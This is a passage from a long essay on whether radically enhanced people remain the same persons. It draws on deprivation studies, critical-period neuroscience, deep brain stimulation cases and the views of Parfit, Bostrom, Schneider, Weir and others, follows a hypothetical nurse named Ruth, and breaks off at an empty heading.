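| Disinhibited social engagement | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Autism symptoms | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Inattention and overactivity | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Emotional problems, rated by parents | −0.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Low IQ was far more common in the deprived group at 6 and 11, but by adulthood the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The social difference hardly changed over the same years. These children had spent two decades in stable and supportive families, so their surroundings probably don't explain why it persisted. Of the human evidence, this comes closest to showing that an early trace can survive a large gain in mental ability.

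Severe impairment mostly disappeared, but some milder effects on thinking seem to have remained. The earlier results could have missed these, because an IQ of 80 is a low threshold and the adult test used only two kinds of task. In *The impact of childhood deprivation on adult neuropsychological functioning*, Golm, Sarkar and colleagues used more specific tests on the same adoptees 20 years on. PsyPost's *Even short periods of childhood deprivation can cause lasting neurological changes* reports their view that early deprivation may leave lasting cognitive deficits. Brain scans suggest the same. According to Neuroscience News' *Severe childhood deprivation has longstanding impacts on brain size in adulthood*, the differences in adult brain volume linked to deprivation were also linked to lower IQ.

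The group figures also don't show that the people whose IQ rose were the same people whose social difficulties lasted. None of the problems in the table is a value. A woman who talks to strangers as if they were old friends may have exactly the same values as her neighbours. But the social effect does resemble a change in how a person forms attachments, which could affect whom she comes to love.

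Emotional problems followed a different course. At 6 they were about equally common in all the groups, but by 23 they were three to four times as common in the deprived group as in the others. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suggest that early stress might have left a vulnerability that only adult life exposed, or that the emotional problems might have resulted from growing up with the other difficulties. Either way, the first years of life had an effect that didn't show at 6. Anyone checking the enhanced Ruth for traces of her childhood could likewise miss them by looking too soon.

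Fifteen people in the most deprived group, about a fifth of those seen as adults, had none of these problems at any assessment. The most recent paper on the adoptees, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), examined why some improved more than others. Children who had received psychological therapy or special help at school by the age of 11 tended to improve more afterwards in autism symptoms, attention, social behaviour and IQ. However, the study was observational, and about 64% of the children with more autism symptoms received help, compared with 39% of the rest. Children with severe symptoms have more room to improve even without help, which could explain the association. The association persisted within the group with more symptoms, which makes this explanation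 less likely but does not rule it out. Childhood help had no significant association with mental health in adulthood.

A randomized trial is better at showing what later care can change. Lucy King and Kathryn Humphreys point out in AJP Audio (2023), a podcast of the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, that families who adopt may choose children who are already doing well. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by drawing names from a hat. Its researchers recruited 136 children, with an average age of 22 months, from six institutions in the city and assigned half of them to foster families trained by the project. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes this procedure and a comparison group of 72 children who had always lived with their own families. The researchers let children in the other half leave the institutions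 later, and a number of them did, so the measured benefit of foster care is probably smaller than the benefit of having a family instead of none.

In early adulthood, people assigned to foster care had an average IQ nine points higher than those assigned to the usual care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined assessments from nearly 20 years. Psychiatric News' *Quality Family Placement Has Dramatic Impact on Child Development, AJP Study Finds* reports that the foster-care group also had lower rates of mental disorder, and that both advantages lasted across two decades. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that foster care reduced irritability at 16.

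Later experience can considerably reduce the effects of early deprivation without removing them entirely. In Bucharest, better care improved feeling as well as thinking. The Romanian adoptees who went to Britain also received better care, but they still differed socially and emotionally from people who had never been deprived. The two results are compatible because the Bucharest trial compared deprived children who were offered a family with deprived children who were not, while the British study compared deprived children with children who had not been deprived.

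Neither project shows exactly when the damage was done. Nearly all the adoptees entered institutions soon after birth, so those who stayed longest were also the oldest when they left. A long stay might be harmful because of its length or because of the particular months it covered. The Bucharest project randomly chose which children went to foster care, but not how old they were at the time, so differences by age within the foster group may have causes other than age.

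### How critical periods close

A critical period is a stretch of development during which a particular kind of experience shapes a brain circuit much more strongly than it does before or after. Animal experiments can control the timing exactly. In classic experiments in the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one of a kitten's eyes for part of its first months, then reopened it. The eye was healthy, but the kitten saw almost nothing with it, because cells in its visual cortex now responded mostly to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer had no such effect.

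Later research, mostly on rodents, found much of the mechanism. It works roughly as follows.

1. In a very young cortex, the cells that excite their neighbours are already active, but the cells that inhibit them are immature. Signals from the eyes are hard to separate from the background activity.
2. Inhibitory cells mature, partly because of the visual experience itself. Inhibition suppresses the background, so the cortex can now respond to differences between the two eyes in the timing and strength of their signals. The critical period begins.
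3. Connections from the more active eye grow stronger, and connections from the less active eye weaken. If one eye is closed, the open eye takes over.
4. Mesh-like structures called perineuronal nets, made of proteins and sugars, form around many of the inhibitory cells. Together with other molecular brakes, they stabilize the existing connections, and the critical period ends.

*Inhibitory Threshold for Critical-Period Activation in Primary Visual Cortex* (Fagiolini and Hensch, 2000) reports that the critical period did not start in mice that lacked an enzyme for making GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Diazepam, a drug that strengthens the effect of GABA, started it in these mice, even in adults. So the start of the critical period depends on the state of the circuit rather than the animal's age as such.

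In *Reactivation of Ocular Dominance Plasticity in the Adult Visual Cortex* (2002), Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with an enzyme that breaks down the nets. Closing one eye then made the cortex respond more to the other, as it would in a young rat. In 2006, they used the enzyme on adult rats that had had one eye closed since youth. They also opened that eye and closed the good one, and sight in the deprived eye recovered.

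In that recovery, dissolving the nets made the circuit changeable, and new experience then changed it. The enzyme could not have restored the rat's sight by itself, because it doesn't specify how a seeing cortex is wired. If a future treatment made Ruth's brain as plastic as a child's, what happened to her old attachments would similarly depend on her experiences while the effect lasted. Her bond with her brother might strengthen if she spent a month at home with him, or weaken if she spent it among strangers.

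Fear follows a similar pattern. If a young rat learns to fear a sound and researchers then play it repeatedly without harming the rat, the fear disappears for good. In an adult, the same training only suppresses the fear, which can return. Gogolla and colleagues (2009), in *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure*, broke down the nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and found that adult animals could then lose a fear completely, as young ones do. But this worked only for fears learned after the treatment, not for those learned while the nets were in place. If human attachments behaved like this, reopening plasticity at forty would make the attachments Ruth formed afterward easier to erase, but not those from her childhood.

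Young mice learn to prefer bedding that they associate with the company of other mice, and adult mice mostly do not. In *Oxytocin-Dependent Reopening of a Social Reward Learning Critical Period with MDMA*, Nardou and colleagues (2019) found that one dose of MDMA restored this kind of learning in adults for about two weeks. In 2023 the same laboratory reported similar results for several psychedelic drugs. A preference for one kind of bedding is far from a moral outlook, but it is closer to a value than eyesight is.

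Evidence from people is much thinner. In *Valproate Reopens Critical-Period Learning of Absolute Pitch* (2013), Gervain and colleagues gave young men either a placebo or valproate, an epilepsy drug that loosens one of the molecular brakes on plasticity in mice. Those on valproate became somewhat better at naming notes by ear, a skill people rarely acquire unless they start in early childhood. The trial was small and did not test whether the drug could undo earlier learning, and no experiment has erased an early value or attachment from a human adult.

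### From injury to enhancement

Injury and deprivation are poor models of enhancement because they reduce a mind's abilities. The Iowa patients may have failed to learn morality later because they had lost the capacity to learn it. An enhanced mind would have a greater capacity to learn than usual, and might repair in a week what therapy could not repair in twenty years. The Romanian adoptees did gain a great deal of ability, but only enough to reach the ordinary human range.

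The importance of order does carry over. Damage to one region had different results depending on whether moral learning had already taken place, and closing an eye had different results depending on whether the nets had formed. For an enhancement, the corresponding question is which parts of a mind are already stable when it arrives. Improving Ruth's memory at age two, unlike at forty, would alter how she learned morality, and might do so even if the enhancement worked perfectly and caused no medically detectable harm.

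Many people would like to learn languages or music as easily as a child does, and the obvious way to achieve this is to loosen the brakes on plasticity, such as the nets. But the same brakes may also be holding other things in place. Whether a treatment could free the circuits for language without affecting those for attachment would depend on how locally it acted. The enzyme acted only where the researchers injected it, but a drug like MDMA reaches the whole brain.

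### Electrodes in adult brains

Deep brain stimulation is the clearest case of doctors deliberately altering brain circuits in adults. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device in the chest, which sends regular electrical pulses. Doctors use the treatment mainly for the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

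In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but also made him so manic that he ran up debts and got into trouble with the police. Turning it off ended the mania but left him severely disabled. The doctors could not find a setting that avoided both problems, so they asked him to choose while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens* (Mantione and colleagues, 2014) describes a milder change in a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never paid much attention to Johnny Cash, but after the treatment he listened to almost nothing else. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before.

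Stories like these have supported a large philosophical literature on whether stimulation changes who a patient is. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2021), in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble*, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of philosophical papers about changes in personality, identity and the self, but very few first-hand studies testing whether such changes occur. Much of the debate rested on a few cases repeated from paper to paper. The changes may still occur, but nobody knows how common they are, or how often the current causes them, rather than reduced medication, the progress of the disease, or the shock of recovering after years of disability.

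Even taken at face value, the best-known cases are weak evidence for path dependence. The Johnny Cash fan's old preferences came back when the current stopped, so his history with other music was evidently still stored in his brain while the stimulation overrode it. A value can therefore seem to have vanished when it is only inactive. If the enhanced Ruth no longer felt anything for the harbour, that alone would not show that her attachment had gone.

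The doctors of the man who chose the psychiatric hospital trusted the answer he gave with the stimulator off, presumably because mania impairs judgement. With most enhancements, it would be less clear whether to trust the person's judgement from before or after the change. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, considers people who use precise control of the brain to alter their own experience. Someone who asks for less anxiety may afterwards stop valuing the caution it gave her, and someone who asks for less grief may come to care less about the person she lost. Letting the earlier self veto changes would forbid some that people reasonably want. But if the later self decides, almost any change will look like a success, because the later self's contentment is itself a product of the change, as it is for adults who approve of having grown up.

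### When observers see a different person

Phineas Gage, an American railway worker, survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron bar through the front of his brain. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* recounts that he had been courteous and diligent but became openly antisocial, and that his friends said "Gage is no longer Gage". Experimental philosophers and psychologists have since studied why people say such things.

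Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, asked people to imagine a man who receives a brain transplant after a car accident. In different versions, he lost the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his life, or his moral conscience, among other things. People were most inclined to say that he was no longer the same person when he had lost his conscience. In other experiments in the paper, including one about meeting a friend again after decades apart, people similarly treated moral traits as more important to identity than memories, tastes and perception.

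Their next study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), surveyed 248 relatives of people with one of three neurodegenerative diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often changes a person's moral behaviour early on, Alzheimer's disease mainly attacks memory at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mostly affects movement. Relatives saw the greatest loss of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Changes in moral traits best predicted their answers, and memory loss by itself had no measurable effect. The relatives had lived with the patients for years, so the result does not depend on imagined transplants.

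Under Locke's memory test, the later Ruth is the same person even if she feels nothing for the brother she remembers perfectly. Many of the people in these studies would hesitate to agree.

However, they may not be answering Locke's question. A daughter who says that her father has become a different man usually still visits him, signs his forms and expects to inherit his house. She may mean only that his character has changed greatly. Wilson argues in *Enhancement and Identity* that people without philosophical training regularly confuse numerical identity with a person's conception of himself, and that this affects how they think about enhancement. The experiments measure when people judge that someone has become a different person, but cannot establish whether those judgements are correct.

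*Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (Tobia, 2015) gives a good reason not to treat people's judgments about whether someone is still the same person as a guide to numerical identity. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after an accident like Gage's, and others read about a cruel man who became kind. The changes were equally large, but participants were more likely to say that the man was no longer the same if he had become worse. Whether a person still exists can hardly depend on whether we approve of the change. One possible explanation for the difference is that many people believe everyone is good deep down, so they think improvement reveals the real person and decline hides him.

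If the same bias applies to enhancement, Ruth's old colleagues from the ward would readily call her the same person after a change that made her more patient and generous. They would hesitate after one that made her cold, even if it had changed her just as much.

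## A person enhanced step by step for centuries

Transhumanists usually imagine enhancement as a long series of changes, each small enough that the person's friends might not notice it. *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) describes such a life. In 2025 you buy an internet connection for your retina, and then extra neural circuitry for your working memory. By 2040 nanotechnology is extending your life. By 2060 many small alterations have made you a posthuman, and you have little in common with unenhanced people, who seem intellectually disabled to you. By 2600 you are superintelligent, able to far outperform the best human brains in practically every field, and the only real difference between you and an artificial intelligence of standard design is that you used to be human.

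The argument doesn't depend on the dates, though nobody could buy a retinal internet connection in 2025. Suppose Ruth is forty in 2025 and lives this life, reaching 615 in 2600. In describing the last stage, Schneider assumes an answer to the causal question. If Ruth's origin is the only real difference between her and a standard AI, none of her values still come from the harbour or the chapel, since a standard AI would not share values that did. Schneider does not defend this assumption. She is sketching what transhumanists generally hope for, in order to ask whether anyone should want it.

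### What Ruth cannot lose

A café's espresso machine is still the same machine after the barista switches it off, but not after it melts. Philosophers call a property essential if a thing cannot lose it and continue to exist. Schneider applies this idea to enhancement:

1. An enhancement benefits Ruth only if she is the one who enjoys the results.
2. If it removes one of her essential properties, she stops existing, and someone else enjoys the results.
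3. Such an enhancement therefore cannot benefit her, however good the new mind's life is.

Schneider compares knowingly choosing such a change to suicide. Bostrom's comparison with growing up challenges step 1, at least for demanding standards of identity. But most people who hope to become superintelligent expect to be there when it happens, so they need to know which of their properties are essential. Schneider sets out four answers:

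- Ruth is a soul, or non-physical mind. She survives if the same soul stays with her altered brain.
- Ruth is the matter of her body and brain. She can learn as much as she likes, but replacing her neurons with chips would end her life.
- Ruth is a pattern, made up of her memories and her overall psychology. A change of material is harmless if it preserves the pattern.
- There is no self, only a stream of experiences without an owner. Ruth's survival is not an issue, though she might still want the universe to contain more intelligence.

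On the soul and material views, Ruth could stop caring about everything the nurse cared about and still be Ruth. But on the pattern view, her values are part of her pattern, so losing enough of them could end her existence. Transhumanists generally hold the pattern view, since they tend to think of the mind as a program that could run on different hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which can last for years although the water is always changing.

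### How much of the pattern may change

Nobody keeps exactly the same pattern for long. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this fact against Locke. Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes a brave officer who remembers the flogging, and ends up as a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's memory test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Parfit's overlapping chains avoid this contradiction. Schneider considers a similar repair, in which an enhancement is safe if it changes the brain much as the brain naturally changes itself.

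Radical enhancements would not resemble natural change, however, and Schneider objects that transhumanists have not explained how much of the pattern may change or how quickly. On this view, erasing all of Ruth's childhood memories would destroy something essential, while tiny machines that repaired her ageing cells would not. It is less clear whether she could lose a few bad chess habits, or all memory of an unhappy relationship, without losing something essential. A memory chip to help her through law school, or a new sense such as echolocation, might also be too sharp a break. Becoming superintelligent would probably involve many changes of this middling size.

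In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from a later book, Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow one continuous path through space and time. This would help with the problem of copies, which arises when a computer runs someone's mind. It wouldn't help here, because Ruth follows such a path through every enhancement, however much her mind changes.

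Most useful concepts, such as baldness, have vague edges, but vagueness is more worrying when a customer wants to know whether a procedure will kill her. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, doubt that experiments could settle the question, because someone with all of Ruth's memories would say that she was Ruth whichever theory of identity was true. They recommend "metaphysical humility" about radical enhancement and want regulators to make sellers explain the identity debate to customers, much as clinics offer counselling before a genetic test.

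### Bostrom's seven conditions

Bostrom starts with Joe Bloggs, who admits that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Turning into Haydn still might not be good for Bloggs, who might not survive the change, since he would lose all his memories, goals and skills and his entire personality. Becoming posthuman need not involve any of these losses. Ruth could still remember her childhood and pursue her old aims while gaining abilities that Haydn never had.

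The case for preserved identity is easiest to make if the only change is a longer healthy life. Bostrom would worry that an operation to stop him ageing might go wrong, but not that its success would keep him from waking up. He finds radical gains in intelligence or emotional capacity less clear-cut, and lists seven conditions under which the case is strongest. The table also shows which of these conditions require traces of the nurse in the later Ruth's values.

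| Condition | Does it require a trace? |
| --- | --- |
| (a) The changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing old ones | No |
| (b) They happen gradually over a long period | No |
| (c) Ruth freely and competently chooses each step | No. Her current values guide each choice, but a later step may remove them |
| (d) The new capacities leave her able to use the old ones periodically | No |
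| (e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions | Yes, in the case of the desires and dispositions |
| (f) She keeps many of her old relationships and social connections | Yes, if keeping a relationship includes caring about the person |
| (g) The change fits her life story and her idea of herself | Partly. Her story must make sense of her values, but it could be mistaken about where they came from |

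(Strictly, even (e) could hold without a trace, if the desires she kept were ones that every mind of her ability would have.)

Bostrom doesn't treat these conditions as strict requirements, and thinks that enough of a person's identity could survive if some of them failed. But it matters which ones fail. If only (a) to (d) hold, Ruth has chosen every step and kept every ability, but she may care about nothing that the nurse cared about. She would be rather like a Bloggs who had gradually turned into Haydn and could still do whatever Bloggs used to do. The contrast with Haydn therefore depends mostly on (e), (f) and (g), the conditions that involve traces. Bostrom argues only that a posthuman could in principle meet all seven, and leaves open whether a mind that kept learning for centuries would.

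Condition (f) depends on other people too, since Ruth cannot keep her relationship with her brother for long unless his life is also extended. Condition (g) raises a different problem. The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd hold that a person needs an integrated story of her own life, as well as the usual psychological connections. Turner and Schneider point out that wearable cameras can already record someone's days for editing into such a story. If an implant composed Ruth's story, it could revise the story after each enhancement, so the story might always fit the latest one.

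Even if Ruth lost nothing, the nurse might become a very small part of her. By 2600, Ruth's first forty years make up 6.5% of her life. If she takes in ten times as much in each enhanced year as she used to, those forty years account for only 0.7% of everything she has taken in. Connectedness, as Parfit defines it, depends on how many links remain, not on what share of the later mind they make up, so a Ruth who keeps every link stays close to the nurse no matter how much she adds. Someone who thinks that share matters would be less reassured.

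### Walker's reply to the identity objection

In Walker (2008), *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, the objection begins with Aristotle. He thought that your friend would not survive becoming a god, so wishing this for him, even because you want the best for him, would amount to wishing him out of existence.

Walker argues that adults may volunteer for dangerous experiments on their own brains, while a child or an embryo cannot. But if Aristotle is right, the nurse can agree only to her own death and the reuse of her matter. The resulting posthuman is a new person who never consented, just like one engineered from an embryo in a laboratory. The nurse also could not appeal to her right to do as she likes with her own body, because her rights end when she stops existing.

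Walker imagines a man with a flesh-eating disease whose doctors replace his legs, then his organs, and eventually his neurons with equally good artificial parts. He ends up with no human tissue, yet everyone who knows him takes him to be the same man. The case challenges the view, which Aristotle may have held, that a person must remain a member of the human species. Walker also suspects that we imagine the friend becoming a god in an instant. If the friend became a little wiser every year, it would be much more natural to say that he had survived. On this "gradualist" view, Ruth could not demand to become posthuman overnight, but she could claim a right to each of many small steps.

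Walker then wonders whether the change even has to be slow for someone to remain the same individual. He invents a species, *Homo lamarkian*, whose babies look human until they are two days old and then turn overnight into adults who already know their language and culture. These people might reasonably say that each adult is the same individual as the baby. If someone objects that their transformation is natural and Ruth's is not, Walker replies that people already shape themselves by choosing their friends, work and education, and that technology would extend this freedom to their biology.

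Walker presents these replies as hints that need further work, and gradualism does need some limit. He says that nobody could survive becoming a bacterium. Surgeons could make that change slowly, a few cells at a time, but taking a century over it seems unlikely to save anyone. Survival seems to depend on how much of the person is left at the end, and slowness alone does not guarantee that anything will be.

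### An unbroken chain with almost no direct links

Slow change guarantees continuity in Parfit's sense, but that continuity may amount to little. Suppose that half of the direct psychological links between Ruth and her later selves disappear every 50 years. The share left after *t* years is then 0.5 to the power *t*/50.

| Interval | Direct links left |
| --- | --- |
| 1 day | 99.996% |
| 10 years | 87% |
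| 50 years | 50% |
| 200 years | 6% |
| 575 years (2025 to 2600) | 0.035% |

Nearly all of the links survive each day, so Ruth is always strongly connected to herself on the following day and the chain never breaks. But only about 345 of every million links to the nurse of 2025 remain in 2600. The 50-year half-life is invented, and real links would not all fade at the same rate. An implant might preserve all of Ruth's memories while her desires faded at this rate or faster.

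Glannon thought that a person has no stake in stages of her life to which she is not psychologically connected, so he would presumably advise the nurse not to care about the Ruth of 2225. Bostrom doubts that the connections must weaken so much, and replies that even if they eventually do, surviving and continuing to develop can be better than dying. He also does not think that the prospect of a very long life would itself make someone a different person. A condemned man who is pardoned the day before his execution may gain 40 years, multiplying his remaining life by more than 14,000, but he is still the same person. Bostrom's reply gives the nurse a good reason to stop ageing, because she would otherwise die within decades and her next few decades would be closely connected to her present, but it gives her a weaker reason to care what happens in 2600.

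David Lewis accepted a conclusion close to Glannon's premise. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, a person is a maximal collection of brief "person-stages" that all stand in the right mental relation to one another. The original paper applied this idea to Methuselah, the biblical figure who lived for 969 years, supposing that his new memories gradually crowd out the old ones. Lewis treated stages more than 137 years apart as too weakly connected to belong to one person, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary. Every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life then counts as a person, so his life contains infinitely many overlapping persons.

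On Lewis's view, if Ruth's links faded like Methuselah's, nobody who was Ruth in 2025 would still exist after 2162, though no event would mark the ending. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts this view with the standard psychological theory, on which a future person can be you without any direct connection to you. On the standard theory, the Ruth of 2600 is the nurse, as long as the chain of connections is unbroken. A complete record of Ruth's memories and desires at every moment would therefore not settle whether the nurse is still alive, because the answer also depends on which theory is correct.

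### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

Parfit thinks there may be nothing left to discover in such disagreements. His main argument uses a range of imaginary operations he calls the Combined Spectrum. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of your cells with ones modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty. You wake with a few of her apparent memories and a new liking for acting. Each further operation replaces slightly more. In the last, the surgeons destroy your brain and body and build a perfect replica of Garbo from new matter.

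You survive the mildest operation, and you clearly do not survive the last one. So there are two possibilities:

- Somewhere in the range there is a sharp line, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between your living and dying.
- In the middle cases, the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap.

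Parfit finds it very hard to believe that a sharp line separates the operations you would survive from those you would not. The operations on either side would be almost identical, and no test could locate the line. At some point in the range, the person who woke up would deny being you, but we would have no reason to trust this belief. Parfit concludes that the question of whether that person would be you can be empty. Once you knew exactly which memories, desires and cells would remain, there would be nothing further to find out.

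A believer in souls can resist this by saying the line falls where your soul departs. Parfit accepts that there could have been evidence for such a view. For example, a Japanese woman might have remembered life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, and archaeologists might have found a bracelet where she remembered burying it. If most people had memories like this that proved accurate, we might have to accept that something other than the brain carries a mind from one life to another. Parfit sees no good evidence of this kind, and plenty of evidence that our psychology depends on our brains and can change by degrees.

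Each case in the Combined Spectrum is a single operation, whereas Ruth changes over centuries. If surgeons slowly turned her into someone just like Garbo, her mind on each day would be strongly connected to her mind on the next. Continuity would then hold throughout, and the woman at the end would count as Ruth, unless we insist on normal causes. Parfit thinks that both continuity and connectedness matter, and that caring only about continuity is indefensible. He would deeply regret losing all memory of his past over the next two days, even if overlapping memories preserved continuity.

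Parfit also imagines people with everlasting bodies whose distinctive psychological connections last only about five hundred years. He suggests that such a person might say of something done long ago, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self". Historians similarly divide one nation's history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England. Parfit admits that this way of speaking suits only lives with sharp breaks. If Ruth changed smoothly, describing how strongly she was connected to the nurse would be more accurate.

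### Why identity may not matter

Parfit's best-known conclusion is that personal identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose that surgeons put each half of your brain into a new body, and that both people wake up with your memories and character. They are two different people, so they cannot both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you than the other. You therefore seem to have ceased to exist. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that you had survived. It would be strange if the survival of the other half made the outcome as bad as death. Parfit infers that you should care whether there will be people who are connected and continuous with you in the right way, not whether any of them *is* you.

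Lewis hoped to keep the common-sense belief that identity matters. On his account, two people were present all along and shared their stages until the operation. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, replied that this does not save that belief. If one of the two dies soon afterwards, that person's wish to survive has failed, even though someone continuous with them lives on. Lewis answered that, before the operation, a shared stage cannot wish for only one of the people to survive. It can wish "let all of us survive" or, more weakly, "let at least one of us survive". The stronger wish fails, but it also fails for the person who lives on, who clearly has what matters in survival. Lewis therefore replaces the ordinary desire to survive with the weaker wish, which comes true. Parfit discussed division because it was easier, but considered the case of Methuselah more important.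 Ruth's life suggests why, since the question of what she should care about arises even though she never divides.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says the value of a future person to you depends on how closely that person is connected to you and how good you think their characteristics are. If hypnosis rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying and his addiction to nicotine, he would be less connected to his future self but more pleased with that self. The nurse might similarly welcome losing her fear of being alone, even though she would then be less connected to her future self. She would feel differently about losing her love for her brother. The next case covers whether she would be right to.

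### Weir's dilemma

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) uses Parfit's conclusion against people who want to become posthuman. On what Weir calls the intuitive view, there is a deep, all-or-nothing fact about whether the later Ruth is the nurse, beyond the facts about her body and psychology. On the revisionary view, which Parfit holds, identity consists only of physical or psychological continuity, and whether someone is the same person sometimes has no definite answer.

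Transhumanists usually say that we should want to become posthuman because we will escape death and live much better lives. Weir argues that this makes sense only on the intuitive view, since Parfit has shown that on the revisionary view our own survival is not what matters. But to explain how a person could survive getting an artificial brain, transhumanists say that a person is a pattern. This is a revisionary view, so it conflicts with their reason for wanting to become posthuman.

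Weir argues against the hope of replacing the whole nervous system, and he leaves open how far his argument applies to milder programmes. It may not apply to Ruth in 2040, when she still has most of her original brain, but by 2600 technology has replaced almost all of it.

#### Keeping the pattern view

A transhumanist could accept the revisionary view and insist that survival matters anyway. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and then learns that a cube is a six-sided solid with square faces. This gives him a reason to value such solids rather than to stop valuing cubes. In the same way, people who learn that their survival consists of unbranching continuity should value that continuity. Weir answers with the example of someone who prizes amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can reasonably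 lose interest. The better comparison depends on whether people value survival *because* they believe it involves a deep further fact. If they would still want to wake up tomorrow after giving up that belief, Sosa's comparison is closer.

The philosopher Mark Johnston agrees with Parfit that identity does not matter in a few bizarre cases, such as division, but thinks it matters in ordinary life. Weir replies that the bizarre cases are the ones transhumanists are proposing. This is a fair point against anyone who wants several copies of himself, but less clearly so against Ruth, who stays one person and changes slowly.

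Weir also thinks Parfit's view gives us only a modest reason to care about the future people who continue our psychology. But on that view, ordinary survival is also no more than psychological continuity, so a nurse who accepts it has about as much reason to care about the Ruth of 2035 as anyone has to care about being alive in ten years. If that reason is too weak to justify an implant, it is also too weak to justify a course of antibiotics. Weir's objection is much stronger over long periods. On the figures above, the Ruth of 2035 keeps 87% of the nurse's links and the Ruth of 2600 keeps almost none. Each Ruth along the way could have a good reason to take the next step, even though the nurse had little reason to want the final result.

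Weir adds that people who value continuity should choose enhancements that change as little as possible. Parfit's example of hypnosis shows that this advice does not always hold, since a change can be worth some loss of connectedness if the person welcomes it. But the nurse's present values determine what she welcomes, and she may be unable to judge a characteristic that no human has ever had.

#### Returning to the intuitive view

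The other option is to accept that identity is a deep fact and argue that it would survive the change. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, imagines replacing someone's brain with silicon circuits 1% at a time. He argues that she would survive the first replacement, because otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing us all. Each later replacement is like the first, so she would survive them all. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not 100%. Unlike Lego, the circuits do the work of neurons, but relying on that difference assumes that preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers needs to prove.

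Some transhumanists expect superintelligent AI to work out which procedures people survive. Weir doubts this, because on the intuitive view a person's survival is a fact independent of body and mind, and no amount of reasoning about those could reveal it. A religious believer can trust God to bring the right person into the next world, but Ruth has to rely on engineers who cannot tell whether they have succeeded. Weir concludes that anyone who holds the intuitive view should keep enhancements moderate. This is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to know what counts as moderate if nobody can tell when a person has ceased to exist.

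#### Giving up one's own survival

Transhumanists could also stop promising that we ourselves will be there in the posthuman future. Bostrom has written elsewhere that it might be satisfactory if only some parts of ourselves survived and flourished. Weir points out that this fits badly with much transhumanist writing, including Bostrom's own *Letter from Utopia*, which is signed "Your Possible Future Self". He finds no appeal in leaving behind digital replicas who are not him, and suspects many transhumanists would feel the same.

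Max More tries to preserve a form of survival by basing it on values instead of memory. According to Hughes, More thinks that people who strongly value transforming themselves can change a great deal in other ways and remain who they are, while those without a strong core of values would lose their identity. On this account, the later Ruth could forget the ward completely and still be the nurse, as long as she fulfilled the nurse's values. Oddly, someone who valued self-transformation above everything else could also turn into almost anything and count as having survived.

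Hughes rejects the idea of a lasting self. He expects long lives and enhanced minds to push liberal societies towards laws and politics that do not assume personal identity, although he cannot say what these would look like. One possibility is a utilitarianism based on Parfit's work, in which people consider the interests of all future persons and give no special weight to their own. Societies might still pretend that selves last because the pretence is useful. Hughes compares this to holding criminals responsible even if neuroscience showed that nobody truly chooses to commit a crime. He admits that it is hard to see what "liberty, equality and fraternity" would mean without individual citizens.

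Weir thinks Hughes's position is open to the same objections as Bostrom's, though he does not examine it in detail. Hughes's position escapes the dilemma, because someone who never promised Ruth her own survival does not need the intuitive view. But it also removes her usual reason for going to the clinic. If all that matters is that the future contains capable and happy minds, engineers could enhance a younger person or build a new mind from nothing. Hughes could still have a reason to start with Ruth if a mind that had once been a nurse would treat other people better than one that had not.

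## A posthuman who no longer cares about the old life

Suppose the Ruth of 2600 is the same person as the nurse, whichever theory of survival is right. She can recall her brother's voice and the ward at four in the morning, but neither interests her any more, and this does not bother her. Has she lost anything? If so, did the nurse have a reason to prevent it?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks she did. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range, and rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he sees nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee. But given what he values now, he thinks it would be a mistake for him to become either.

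### Agar's argument

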